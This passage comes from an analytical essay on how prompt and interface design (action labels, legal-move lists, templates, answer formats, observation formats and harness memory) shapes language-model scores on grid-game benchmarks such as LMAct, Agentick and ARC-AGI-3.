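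### Tests that withhold the meanings on purpose

Some tests, including ARC-AGI-3, don't include descriptions of the actions, because working out what they do is part of the task. The robot results show that an agent can fail such a test even if it would do well with the descriptions. Running the same games with descriptions would show how many failures come from not having them.

The robot results may not carry over to grids, where the effect of a move is much clearer. On the five-by-five board with the key and the door, the agent starts at the left edge. If it tries four unlabelled moves from there, three of them shift the letter A by one cell. The fourth changes nothing, so it could be "left" or "do nothing". Trying it again after a step to the right would show which it is.

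An older experiment suggests that language models can learn unexplained codes on a grid. *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* (Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues, 2023) used a nine-by-nine grid with a hidden goal. The model was given its position as two numbers and chose from the codes 1 to 5, which stood for right, up, left, down and staying put. The prompt listed earlier episodes with their rewards, then the current episode. The first 20 episodes came from random play. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 consistently found a solution within 50 episodes of its own.

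That standard is lenient because only the best of the 50 episodes counted. But the model had two advantages that the robot lacked: each move's effect appeared as an exact change in two numbers, and there were many examples to learn from.

### Codes that attract the model

Mirchandani and colleagues numbered the actions from 1 because they had noticed in early experiments that models might "default" to the code 0 whenever it was one of the options. They suggest that the models were biased towards the token itself, whatever it stood for. Starting the codes at 1 seemed to reduce the problem.

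They make this remark about CartPole, a task without a grid in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, but they also numbered the grid's actions from 1. They give no figures, and the models are several generations old, so the remark is a good reason to check for such a bias but doesn't show how large it is in current models.

A bias like this could look like skill or incompetence, depending on how the researchers assigned the codes. Suppose a model on the five-by-five board always answers 0, whatever the board shows. If 0 means down, as in the prompt that Sandfuchs and colleagues printed, the agent collects the key in two moves and then bumps against the bottom edge. If 0 means up, it goes to the top left corner and never gets the key. The model's measured success rate at reaching the key would be 100% in the first case and 0% in the second.

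A bias toward the first move in a list, or toward the move labelled A, would cause the same problem. Reassigning the codes and shuffling the list between episodes would show which bias the model has. If it keeps choosing 0 after 0 changes from down to up, the bias is toward the code. If it keeps going down under a new code, the bias is toward the direction. If it keeps choosing the first move listed, the bias is toward the position in the list.

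### Adding useless actions

*Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Carta, Romac and colleagues, 2023) varies the number of actions in BabyAI-Text, a prose version of the grid game BabyAI. Flan-T5, a language model with 780 million parameters, was trained to walk to a named object. The first version listed only the three useful actions, "turn left", "turn right" and "go forward". A second version added "pick up", "drop" and "toggle", and a third also added "sleep", "do nothing" and "think".

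The model didn't write its answer freely. For each available action, the harness calculated how likely the model was to produce that action's name:

score(action) = P(first token | prompt) × P(second token | prompt, first token) × …

It then rescaled the scores to add to 1 and picked an action at random with those probabilities. This made invalid replies impossible, but the wording of each name affected its score. For instance, a name made of two tokens with probability 0.5 each scores 0.25, less than a single-token name with probability 0.3.

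Adding useless actions slowed the three other agents' learning but had no visible effect on the language model's. After the first 50,000 training steps, the language model's success rate was about the same as the best other agent's when there were three actions, and 0.35 higher when there were nine.

The other agents were a small network often used for text games, a network that received the grid as symbols, and a version of Flan-T5 with most of its pretraining removed. They had to learn by trial and error that "sleep" doesn't help them reach a green ball. An agent choosing at random picks a useful action every time with three actions, half the time with six and a third of the time with nine.

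Carta and colleagues suggest that the language model quickly learned to discard the useless actions, but it may hardly have needed to learn this. Even before training, only the three navigation actions had a high probability on test prompts that asked it to go to an object.

The experiment is limited because each agent trained only twice per condition, and because Carta and colleagues deliberately chose clearly irrelevant actions ("sleep", "do nothing" and "think"). An action called "walk" that did nothing would be a harder test, since the model's knowledge of English would then hurt its performance.

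One test used misleading names, swapping "turn left" and "turn right" throughout training. The model did worse at the very beginning but then learned about as fast as it did with the correct names, so training can override a name's usual meaning.

After training, however, the model depended heavily on the exact action names. When Carta and colleagues replaced them with synonyms, such as "move ahead" for "go forward", its success rate fell by 87%, to 0.12. Replacing the names of objects and colours with invented words lowered the rate by only 13%. Changing the action names can therefore make a trained agent appear unable to navigate.

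### Legal moves in the prompt, by state format

Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues (2025), in *LMAct*, tested the effect of listing legal moves separately. Their benchmark has six tasks, in which a model sees an expert's episodes and then plays. They ran each task with and without the list (except crosswords, where a list would be far too long), and with and without a request to reason first. Each combination had 100 episodes, with one expert episode in the prompt.

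One task is a grid world with a ten-by-ten floor surrounded by walls, where the agent has 25 steps to reach a target. The model receives the state as a text grid (rows of words such as "wall", "tile" and "player"), as the coordinates of the player and the target, or as an image. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the agent reached the target, averaged over the two reasoning settings. Two of the models couldn't process images.

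| Model | Text grid, no list | Text grid, list | Coordinates, no list | Coordinates, list | Image, no list | Image, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 29.5 | 37.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 8.5 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 11.0 | 14.0 | 13.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.0 | 43.5 | 20.0 | 14.0 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.0 | 32.0 | 22.0 | 23.0 | 27.5 | 33.0 |
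| GPT-4o | 56.5 | 49.5 | 71.0 | 74.0 | 61.0 | 58.5 |
| o1-mini | 21.0 | 26.5 | 85.5 | 83.5 | – | – |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 97.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 | – | – |
| o1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 83.5 | 84.0 |

On average, the list raised success by 0.9 points with text grids and 2.2 points with images, and lowered it by 0.9 points with coordinates. None of the 22 individual changes is as large as two standard errors.

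The state format mattered far more. Without the list, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached the target every time from the text grid but only 29.5% of the time from images. o1-mini reached it 21.0% of the time from the text grid and 85.5% of the time from coordinates, which are also text.

The list could add little information in this task, because the expert episode had already shown the model the names of the moves and the floor had no obstacles. Even if the list left out moves into the outer walls, it would contain an average of 3.6 of the four moves across the hundred cells.

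Tic-tac-toe is different because a list of legal moves tells the model which squares are empty. All eight models tested with text grids scored higher on average when they had the list, as did four of the six tested with images. On a scale where a win is 1 and a loss is −1, o1's average score rose from 0.58 to 0.75 with text and from 0.43 to 0.56 with images. Some of the gain with images may come from models reading the empty squares off the list instead of the picture.

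In chess, the list usually helped a little, but the models lost nearly every game either way. The clearest exception was GPT-4o when it was given the game as a record of the moves so far and answered without reasoning first. It scored −0.63 without the list and −0.88 with it, although according to a table caption in the paper, the list always helped. Perhaps the record alone looked more like the published games in the model's training data, so the model could just continue it.

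The harness replaced every illegal move with a random legal one, which probably made the list look less useful than it was. A model that picks an occupied square in tic-tac-toe still gets a legal move, which may even win against a random opponent.

In the two tasks without a board, extra information about the legal actions often lowered scores. In the Atari game Phoenix, listing the legal actions lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 42.8 to 8.1 when it answered without reasoning. In the other task, the model controls a simulated running cheetah by giving six numbers each turn. The harness couldn't list the infinitely many legal actions, so it described them as six values between −1 and 1. Adding that description lowered GPT-4o's score from 11.0 to 1.0 but raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 4.7 to 10.2, again without reasoning.

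Because the effects varied so much, Ruoss and colleagues chose the better setting for each model and task before running their main experiments. This keeps an unsuitable prompt from lowering a model's score, but two models in the same chart may have had different prompts. Their ablation switched the list on and off without varying its order, so it doesn't show whether models favoured the moves near the top.

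### Full lists or templates

The description of the cheetah's actions is a kind of template, since it gives the form of an action and the model fills in the details. *The Cognitive Bandwidth Bottleneck* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared templates with full lists of actions in text environments that had no grid. A full list might include "move apple to desk", while the template is "move [OBJ] to [OBJ]". Sixteen models played 100 tasks in each environment. The last column is calculated from the paper's scores, out of 100.

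| Environment | Actions in the full list | Templates | Average score with list minus templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 3 to 10 | 2 | +1.6 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 30 to 40 | 11 | +33.4 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 400 to 600 | 26 | −8.1 |

In ALFWorld, all 16 models did better with the full list. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, scored 87 with the list and 27 with templates. In SciWorld, 13 of the 16 did better with templates. (GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B have identical SciWorld scores in both conditions, which may be a copying error, but leaving one of them out only reduces the average advantage of templates to 7.3 points.)

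Xu and colleagues conclude that templates become better than lists somewhere between about 35 and 500 actions. They argue that a long list is hard to search, while a template requires the model to work out which objects fit. But the number of actions can't be the whole explanation, because the shortest lists, in WebShop, gave almost no advantage. The environments also differ in other ways. In ALFWorld, the list reveals facts about the objects, and a model using templates also has to name those objects exactly as the environment does.

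Xu and colleagues ran a better-controlled test within ALFWorld. They kept the tasks the same but added useless actions to the list of about 32 valid ones until it had 1,024 entries. Success fell as the list grew, which shows that a longer list can reduce performance on its own.

The number of actions at which templates became the better choice depended on the model, so a single threshold for all models seems unlikely. DeepSeek-R1, which had scored 65 with the original list and 14 with templates, still did better with the list when it had 1,024 entries. For models that were good at filling in templates, such as Kimi K2 (69 with the list and 35 with templates), the gap narrowed, and templates could overtake the list.

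Some of the harm from long lists may come from old lists left in the prompt. The harness added a new list whenever the available actions changed, and it sent the model the whole history on every turn. With 500 actions and 30 turns, the prompt could contain 15,000 entries, nearly all of them out of date. Repeating the test with only the latest list in the prompt would show how much of the harm comes from the old ones.

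Most grid environments have so few moves that a full list is short. The choice between listing every action and giving a template matters more when an action includes an object or a position. In iVISPAR, the sliding-shapes puzzle, eleven shapes and four directions make 44 possible commands, about as many as in ALFWorld. A game in which the player can click any cell of a 64-by-64 board has 4,096 possible clicks, so a template such as "click [row] [column]" is more practical than a list. The model then has to work out the right row and column, so a counting error can make it click the wrong cell as well as misread the board.

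## Comparing trained players with language models: Agentick

Most of the experiments described so far compared different language models, or one model under different interfaces. *Agentick*, a benchmark from May 2026, also compares language models with players that learn each task from scratch by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learners see pictures and get no written instructions, while the language models get text and an explanation of the task. A ranking that includes both therefore reflects differences between the interfaces as well as between the players.

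### Five versions of one state

The benchmark has 37 grid tasks, including mazes, Sokoban, sliding tiles, chains of keys and doors, and herding sheep into a pen. They fall into six categories: navigation, planning, reasoning, memory, generalization and multi-agent tasks. Each task has four levels of difficulty, and a program generates every layout from a number called a seed. All agents play the same 25 seeds at each level of each task, which makes 3,700 episodes per agent. A separate 2,000 seeds per level are for training.

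The program produces five observations of each state: a text grid with a legend, a prose description, a structured list of facts, a tilted picture of 512 by 512 pixels, and raw arrays of numbers. The paper prints all five for one state, which has an 11-by-11 board where the agent must use a gold key and then a red key to get through two doors to the goal.

The prose description gives the goal's position as "to your right (11 steps)", which is the sum of eight columns to the right and three rows down. Taken literally, the phrase would put the goal outside the room. A reader who knew how the steps were counted, and took "right" to mean further right than up or down, would still be left with four possible cells inside the outer wall.

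The prose also leaves out the inner walls, which the text grid shows. But unlike the text grid, it lists the moves available this turn, omitting "left" because a wall blocks that move.

The developers acknowledge that the formats aren't informationally equivalent. Their example is the tilted picture, in which perspective can hide some cells.

### How the score works

Agents earn different amounts of reward on different tasks, so the benchmark puts them all on one scale:

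score = (agent's return − random player's return) / (expert's return − random player's return)

The return is the reward an agent collects in an episode, averaged over episodes. The expert is a program written for that task, with direct access to the state. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, which is one of the two reward settings in Agentick's *Architecture* page. If the random player succeeds 10% of the time, the expert 90% and the agent 30%, the agent's score is

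(0.3 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25

A score of 0 means the agent did as well as random play, and 1 means it matched the expert. In the paper, scores can exceed 1 because a few of the experts are imperfect, but according to Agentick's *Leaderboard* page, the benchmark clips scores to between 0 and 1.

Clipping makes scores near zero hard to interpret. Because negative scores are set to 0, a random player's bad luck doesn't offset its good luck, and its average score is slightly above 0. In the example above, with 25 episodes, that average would be about 0.03.

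### One integer, or a few sentences first

The largest interface effect in the paper comes from the answer format. The researchers tested Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, on text grids with two prompts. In one, they told it to reply with a single integer from 0 to 5, where 1 means up, 2 means down and so on. In the other, they told it to reason in two to four sentences and then give the integer on the last line. In both cases the model saw the current board but no record of earlier turns.

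| Model | Single integer | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.020 | 0.094 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.023 | 0.228 |

Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.023, but it scored ten times as much on the same boards when it could write a few sentences. From the 0.023 alone, a reader would conclude that the model can't play these games at all, and if the published scores are clipped, that score may be no better than random play.

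A model that must reply with a number has to read the grid, find the route and choose the move before it writes anything. If it could write first, it might note that the key is two cells to the right and use that note to choose the move. So 0.023 measures how well the model picks moves without written working, which is a much narrower ability than playing the game.

The score of 0.228 may also be too low. The researchers made the second prompt by adding instructions to the end of the first, so it told the model to respond with only the number and then to reason before answering. Replies also had a limit of 100 tokens, or roughly 75 English words, which four sentences could use up before the model gave its move. Counting the replies without a usable move under each prompt would show how much of the difference comes from formatting.

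The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on 250,000 examples, each pairing a text grid with the expert's move, and tested it with the same two prompts. It scored 0.447 overall. The examples contained no reasoning, so the model may have learned to choose moves directly from the grid. If so, a single integer could be enough for it to play much better.

The original model scored 0.228 without any training on these tasks. This is better evidence of its ability than the 0.447 it scored after training, because it learned the games as well as the answer format from the training examples.

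Comparing the fine-tuned model's scores under the two prompts would show whether it still gains from reasoning first, but only if it reasons when asked. It might have learned to reply with a bare number whatever the prompt says, which would make the two conditions nearly identical. Reading the model's replies would show whether it reasoned.

At the hard level, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 never solved five of the reasoning tasks, among them Lights Out, in which pressing one light also switches its neighbours. Agentick takes this as a sign that prompting alone can't produce systematic search. But these models had the same limits of 100 tokens per turn and no memory of earlier turns, so they couldn't carry a plan from one move to the next. The test is worth repeating with a longer limit and a history before anyone blames prompting in general.

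### Text grid against prose

When it reasoned first, Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.228 with text grids and 0.181 with prose. The other Qwen models also did better with grids, so the advantage of grids probably isn't due to chance. The researchers suggest that compact grids suit spatial reasoning better than wordy descriptions.

That may be right, but the printed example suggests the simpler explanation that the prose contains less information. A model that isn't told where the inner walls are will walk into them, even if it reads English well. The list of available moves partly makes up for this by revealing the walls next to the agent. The difference of 0.047 is therefore the net effect of at least three things: the form of the text, the missing walls and vague positions, and the list of moves.

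The result also comes from only one kind of prose. Agentick's *Observations* page lists three perspectives and three levels of detail, which make nine combinations. Performance may vary among these as much as it did among the text encodings of ARC puzzles. A description that gives the coordinates of every wall and object, but no list of moves, would test the effect of the text's form more directly.

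### GPT-5 mini against a player trained on pictures

Agentick's launch post calls a comparison fair when different kinds of agent play the same tasks with the same seeds and metrics. The table shows what else differed between three of the agents. PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

| | GPT-5 mini | PPO | Fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.309 | 0.287 | 0.447 |
| Board shown as | Text grid | Tilted picture, in grey, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels | Text grid |
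| Earlier turns | None | The last three pictures | None |
| Written instructions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Training on these tasks | None | 2 million steps for each task and level | 250,000 expert moves |
| Separate models | 1 | 148 | 1 |

GPT-5 mini is a single general model that had never trained on the benchmark, while "PPO" refers to 148 players, each trained on one task at one level. The paper states that the agents' training isn't matched and that it aims to show how the different approaches compare as they are.

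GPT-5 mini outscored PPO by 0.022, less than half the 0.047 that Qwen3.5-4B lost when it read prose instead of grids. If GPT-5 mini also lost 0.047 with prose, it would score 0.262 and fall behind PPO. It might lose more or nothing, since the researchers tested it only with text grids. Changing the answer format changed Qwen3.5-4B's score by 0.205, more than nine times GPT-5 mini's lead over PPO.

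PPO's interface may have limited its performance too. The hardest boards are up to 20 cells wide, and if a board of that width filled the shrunken picture, each cell would be about four pixels across. Removing the colour also makes a gold key harder to tell from a red one, although the two may still differ in brightness. PPO might do better with the arrays of numbers that the benchmark can supply instead, which avoid both problems.

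PPO's score also depends on how long it trained. It scored 0.226 after 500,000 steps per player and 0.287 after 2 million, a rise almost three times GPT-5 mini's lead. The learning curves had nearly levelled off by then, so more of the same training might not add much, but a different algorithm could.

The size of GPT-5 mini's lead over PPO depends on how the scores are averaged. The overall scores in the paper match an average that gives the six categories equal weight. Generalization has three tasks and planning has nine, so each generalization task counts three times as much as a planning task. Generalization is also where GPT-5 mini has its largest lead over PPO, 0.437 to 0.163. The Leaderboard page instead describes an average over all tasks and levels. Weighting each category score by its number of tasks gives 0.301 for GPT-5 mini and 0.295 for PPO, which shrinks the lead to 0.006.

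The order of the two agents also changes with difficulty.

| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.494 | 0.332 | 0.223 | 0.189 |
| PPO | 0.606 | 0.277 | 0.160 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, reasoning first | 0.445 | 0.259 | 0.110 | 0.098 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B | 0.647 | 0.467 | 0.369 | 0.303 |

The paper labels these figures success rates, but they are probably normalised scores, because each agent's four figures average to its overall score. PPO did better than GPT-5 mini on the easy boards and worse on the rest. PPO would have ranked first on a benchmark with a larger share of easy boards.

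PPO's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.21 to 0.37, which includes GPT-5 mini's score. The paper gives no interval for GPT-5 mini. Chance alone should produce a much narrower interval over 3,700 episodes, so the width probably comes from differences in PPO's scores between tasks. If so, a different set of 37 grid tasks could easily have reversed the ranking of PPO and GPT-5 mini.

### What the ranking supports

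The fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B played these tasks better than PPO, and its lead is more secure because its interval, 0.38 to 0.52, doesn't overlap with PPO's. But Qwen saw text and copied an expert, while PPO saw small grey pictures and learned by trial and error, so this doesn't show that language models learn grid tasks better than PPO does.

The clearest result about training is that Qwen3.5-4B's score rose from 0.228 to 0.447 after training on expert examples, with the same text grids, prompts and seeds. An earlier version trained on 120,000 examples scored 0.354. The expert examples must account for most of the improvement, although the scores don't distinguish better play from better-formatted answers.

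The category scores also need careful interpretation. On the multi-agent tasks, where the agent chases, avoids or cooperates with scripted characters, PPO scored 0.432 and GPT-5 mini scored 0.150. The researchers attribute the gap to PPO's practice at coordination. But PPO also received the last three pictures, which showed which way a pursuer was moving. GPT-5 mini received only the current grid, so it had to guess the direction. Testing it with the last few grids would show how much of the gap comes from practice.

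GPT-5 mini scored 0.348 on the memory tasks, ahead of PPO's 0.283, even though its harness kept no memory. An agent can evidently get much of that score using only the current board. In one of the four tasks, for example, the agent must ignore decoys and head for a distant goal, which may need no memory if the decoys and the goal are both in view. A higher score in this category therefore isn't good evidence of a better memory.

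The language models were also low-cost versions, which the developers chose over flagship models, so 0.309 is weak evidence of how well the best language models can do. In the latest complete rankings, the fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B still leads and no vision-language model has an entry. The benchmark can draw every state as a picture, but its results so far don't measure the gap between text and images. Submitters choose their own observation format and harness, both of which the leaderboard records, so a later entry could differ from GPT-5 mini's in model, format and prompt at once.

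Running one vision-language model on the same seeds with text grids and then with the tilted pictures would measure the gap between the two formats, apart from the effect of any hidden cells. A third run with PPO's small grey pictures would show how much of the board the model can still read from them.

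## People and models on the same games: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark made up of games whose rules a player has to discover by playing, unlike the static ARC puzzles. ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the ARC benchmarks, released it in March 2026. It compares language models with people, who play the same games but see them in a different form.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games: 25 public games for demonstration, 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private games for a competition on the website Kaggle. Each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, sometimes after a short animation. The possible actions are five keys, an undo and a click on any cell, and each game uses some of them. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win.

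In the game ls20, for example, the player steers a five-by-five-cell block through a maze. Stepping on a plus-shaped switch changes an icon at the edge of the screen, and the icon has to match the shape in the goal box. A bar shrinks with every move. A new player has to work all of this out, including which coloured shape moves.

The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people take on the same level:

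level score = (human actions / model actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

A model that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25% for the level. In official tests, ARC Prize stops a model at five times as many actions as people need, so any level it completes earns at least 4%. Later levels count for more because each level is weighted by its number. In a game with six levels, the weights add up to 21, so the first level is worth 4.8% of the game.

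The human figure is the median among the people who completed that level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 458 members of the public played in a San Francisco testing centre, with one attempt at each game. They received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player as the baseline, but switched to the median because a single lucky choice could set the standard for a level.

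ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two people finished each one. In the published table for the public games, however, only 145 of 342 attempts (42%) finished the game. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. The baseline for a late level therefore comes from the players who were good enough to reach it.

### Pictures for people, numbers for models

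People saw the grid as a coloured picture and acted with keys, buttons and a mouse. An agent receives each frame as a grid of integers from 0 to 15, as ARC Prize's *Game Schema* explains. Developers can turn these numbers into images, and ARC Prize provides templates for agents that do so. In the official tests, the model gets only a text version of each frame and the level number, according to OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*.

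The system prompt tells the model that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win and that its whole reply will carry over to the next turn. According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, the reply can be ordinary text that names an available action, or JSON with exactly one action. A click needs an x and a y from 0 to 63. If the JSON is invalid, the harness tries again without counting an action, so the mistake doesn't directly lower the score. In BALROG, by contrast, an invalid reply led to a default move.

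ARC Prize states that people and models received identical information. For the board, this is roughly true in Larkin and Simon's sense, because anyone with the list of colours could draw the picture from the numbers. But the two formats aren't equally easy to use. A person sees the block in ls20 as one object, while a model that reads the grid as text has to piece it together from five rows of numbers. However, the numbers give exact positions, which a person would have to count or estimate.

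People and models also enter their actions differently. A person clicks on a shape by pointing at it, but a model has to work out the shape's column and row. ARC Prize's standard controls put ACTION1 on the up arrow or the W key, so a person who presses it can guess what it will do. A model can't guess this from the name "ACTION1" or the published system prompt. It can find out by trying the action, as in other tests with undefined action names, but each try counts against its score.

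The difference in format may also affect how players describe the rules. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played the public games. Half of the people's 144 successful playthroughs included a rough description of a rule, for instance that an enemy follows the player's path, compared with 17 of 119 successful playthroughs by models in specialised harnesses. The models' records also contained precise numbers, such as the five row coordinates of an enemy's patrol.

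A model that receives exact positions may be more likely to describe rules in numbers. But the difference could just as well arise because the people spoke while they played, whereas the models produced written records. The VISTA harness keeps past frames as images. If its records contain more rough descriptions than those of the other harnesses, that would be some evidence that the format matters.

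### The launch scores and the argument about perception

At launch, every model scored below 1% on the semi-private games. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%.

A model can score this low even if it solves the first level of nearly every game, and the overall score doesn't distinguish it from a model that solves far fewer levels. Suppose every game had six levels. A model could score about 0.5% by solving the first level of one game in ten at the human pace. It could get the same score by solving the first level of nearly every game with three times as many actions as people.

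ARC Prize considered whether the models were failing because they couldn't read the frames, and concluded that they weren't. The evidence came from researchers who built harnesses around three public games and then tested them on the whole public set. One harness, from Duke University, let the model write and run Python code to search and transform its history. On a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with the Duke harness. On BP35, it scored 0.0% both ways. ("Without a harness" means with ARC Prize's own minimal program, since something has to deliver the frames.)

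*ARC-AGI-3* presents this as clear evidence that neither perception of the frames nor the format of the interface limits frontier models. Spelled out, the argument needs these steps:

1. With the Duke harness, Opus 4.6 played a variant of TR87 almost perfectly.
2. The harness changed the model's strategy, but not how it perceived the frames or sent its actions.
3. Opus 4.6 could therefore perceive the frames and use the action format well enough to play TR87.
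4. All the games use the same kind of frame and the same action format, so what holds for TR87 holds for the others.
5. The low scores must therefore have another cause, such as weak exploration or planning.

The paper states the first step and the conclusion, and leaves most of the rest implicit.

### From one game to all of them

The second step is doubtful because the harness gave the model Python. The frames were still numbers, but a short program can find every cell of one colour without the model counting. Opus 4.6's score of 97.1% shows that it could get what it needed from the frames using code. Without that help, it scored 0.0% on the same game, which could be due to trouble with reading, remembering or planning.

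The fourth step generalizes from one game to all of them. A single success shows that the format doesn't make every game impossible, but not that it is harmless in every game, because the games make different demands on perception. One might have a few large shapes, while another might depend on seeing a thin line or clicking the right cell.

The BP35 result doesn't show whether format affected Opus 4.6's score, because the format was the same in both conditions. In that game, the player moves left and right, falls up or down depending on gravity, and can click green supports to remove them. Opus 4.6 might have misread the board or failed to work out these rules. People also found BP35 much harder than TR87, which 6 of 12 players finished, so two scores of zero on BP35 aren't very surprising.

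Results over more games are a better guide than one success. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* reports that Opus 4.6 scored 36.1% on the public games with Arcgentica, another harness in which the model writes code. Text frames and code were evidently enough for a good part of the public set, but the model still missed almost two thirds of the points.

ARC Prize's later analysis, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, supports its view more directly. The most common failure in 160 replays was that a model noticed what an action did but didn't turn it into a useful rule. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 knew by step 4 that ACTION3 rotated a container, and by step 6 it had seen that ACTION5 poured paint, but it never worked out that it should rotate the container before pouring. It probably couldn't have noticed the rotation if it couldn't read the frames at all.

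But noticing a local change is easier than reading the whole board. GPT-5.5 misidentified ls20, a maze with a switch and a goal, as Breakout, the arcade game with a paddle and a ball. The two games look quite different, so the model may have misread the layout, or it may have read it correctly and chosen a bad analogy.

A small experiment on the game ls20 suggests that the format limited at least one model. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Harsidak Singh Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the game's first level in several formats.

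| What the model received | Actions used | Finished the level |
|---|---|---|
| Raw numbers | 200 to 300 | No |
| A picture | 12 to 24 | Yes |
| A picture and a description of its parts | 12 | Yes |
| The same, with the ability to run Python | 6 | Yes |

People needed about 10 actions. The difference between numbers and pictures is very large, but it comes from a single trial on one level. The counts also seem to be approximate, since the paper gives ranges for a single trial. The experiment has the same weakness as ARC Prize's argument, since one level of ls20 can't show that perception is the main obstacle in all the other games.

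Banwait's larger runs show a smaller effect. The agent, which used the open-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and could write code, scored 63.5% on the public games with a briefing and map of each frame, and 59.4% without them. The two runs also differed in other settings, so better perception may not account for all of the 4.1-point difference.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as perception. Banwait attributes most of the lost points to "perceptual misinduction", defined as a wrong belief about what an object is or does. A player can see a shape correctly and still be wrong about what it does. ARC Prize would count many of these cases as failures to build a model of the game.

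Together, these results show only that a model given text frames can succeed in some games, at least when it can run code. How much text frames lowered the scores of models that couldn't run code is unknown.

### GPT-6 Astra and the effect of memory

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra nearly solved the benchmark. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports its scores on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations so the model can continue them. The table gives the scores in percent at each level of reasoning effort.

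| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |

The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. At the same level, the adapter adds between 35.9 and 80.5 points.

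This difference concerns memory, not whether the grid is shown as text or images. ARC Prize says the two harnesses manage the conversation differently, and mentions no change to the frames. When Astra could keep its reasoning, it recovered nearly all the points missing from its standard score. Someone who saw only the standard score might have blamed the grid of numbers for the missing points.

With the standard harness, Astra did worse at low effort than with reasoning switched off. ARC Prize doesn't explain this. Perhaps a model without hidden reasoning does more of its reasoning in the visible reply, which the standard harness carries forward. At low effort, it may do enough hidden reasoning to write less in the reply, and then lose that reasoning at the end of the turn.

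Astra's 99.9% score is much better evidence for ARC Prize's conclusion about perception than the Opus 4.6 test was. It covers 55 games instead of one, and ARC Prize doesn't normally let models run code in these tests. Astra could evidently read the text frames well enough to play almost perfectly. That doesn't show that the models of March 2026 could read them that well, since Astra may also be much better at reading grids.

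At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. People remember their earlier turns, so in this respect the adapter is closer to the conditions of the human test than the standard harness is. But people had no scratch pad, while Astra could keep exact coordinates in written notes. In one game, it used a single line of shorthand to record its position, what it was carrying and which way it faced.

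### A common interface or each provider's own

At launch, ARC Prize wanted official scores to come from a single minimal interface. If every model gets the same prompt and no special help, the scores depend more on the models and less on the engineers who built the harnesses. ARC Prize also argued that a general intelligence shouldn't need a harness designed for the task, just as the people in its study started without training. A simple interface also makes a model's weaknesses easy to see.

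The argument for using each provider's own settings is that a common interface can suit one model better than another. A model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when the harness discards that reasoning. People who use the model through a commercial product may never encounter this problem, because developers adapt their harnesses to each model. OpenAI made this argument for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score roughly tripled when it kept its reasoning and condensed long conversations.

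The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol scored 38.3% with those settings, compared with an official 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. These scores don't show that Sol is the better player. OpenAI ran its test outside the official environment, presumably on the public games, since ARC Prize keeps the others private, while Opus 5's official score comes from the semi-private games. Opus 5 also played without the memory help that Sol had.

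François Chollet acknowledged that different settings create "a potential parity issue" but found them acceptable if developers clearly report the settings and the cost. Under its *Official Testing Policy*, ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses and labels them separately.

This seems like the right solution because the two scores measure different things. The standard score compares models when they all have to rely on visible notes. The adapter score measures what a model can do with the memory its developers designed for it, and is the more natural one to compare with people. Neither harness lets the model see what people saw, so a comparison with people still involves a difference in format.

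### Agents that choose their own format

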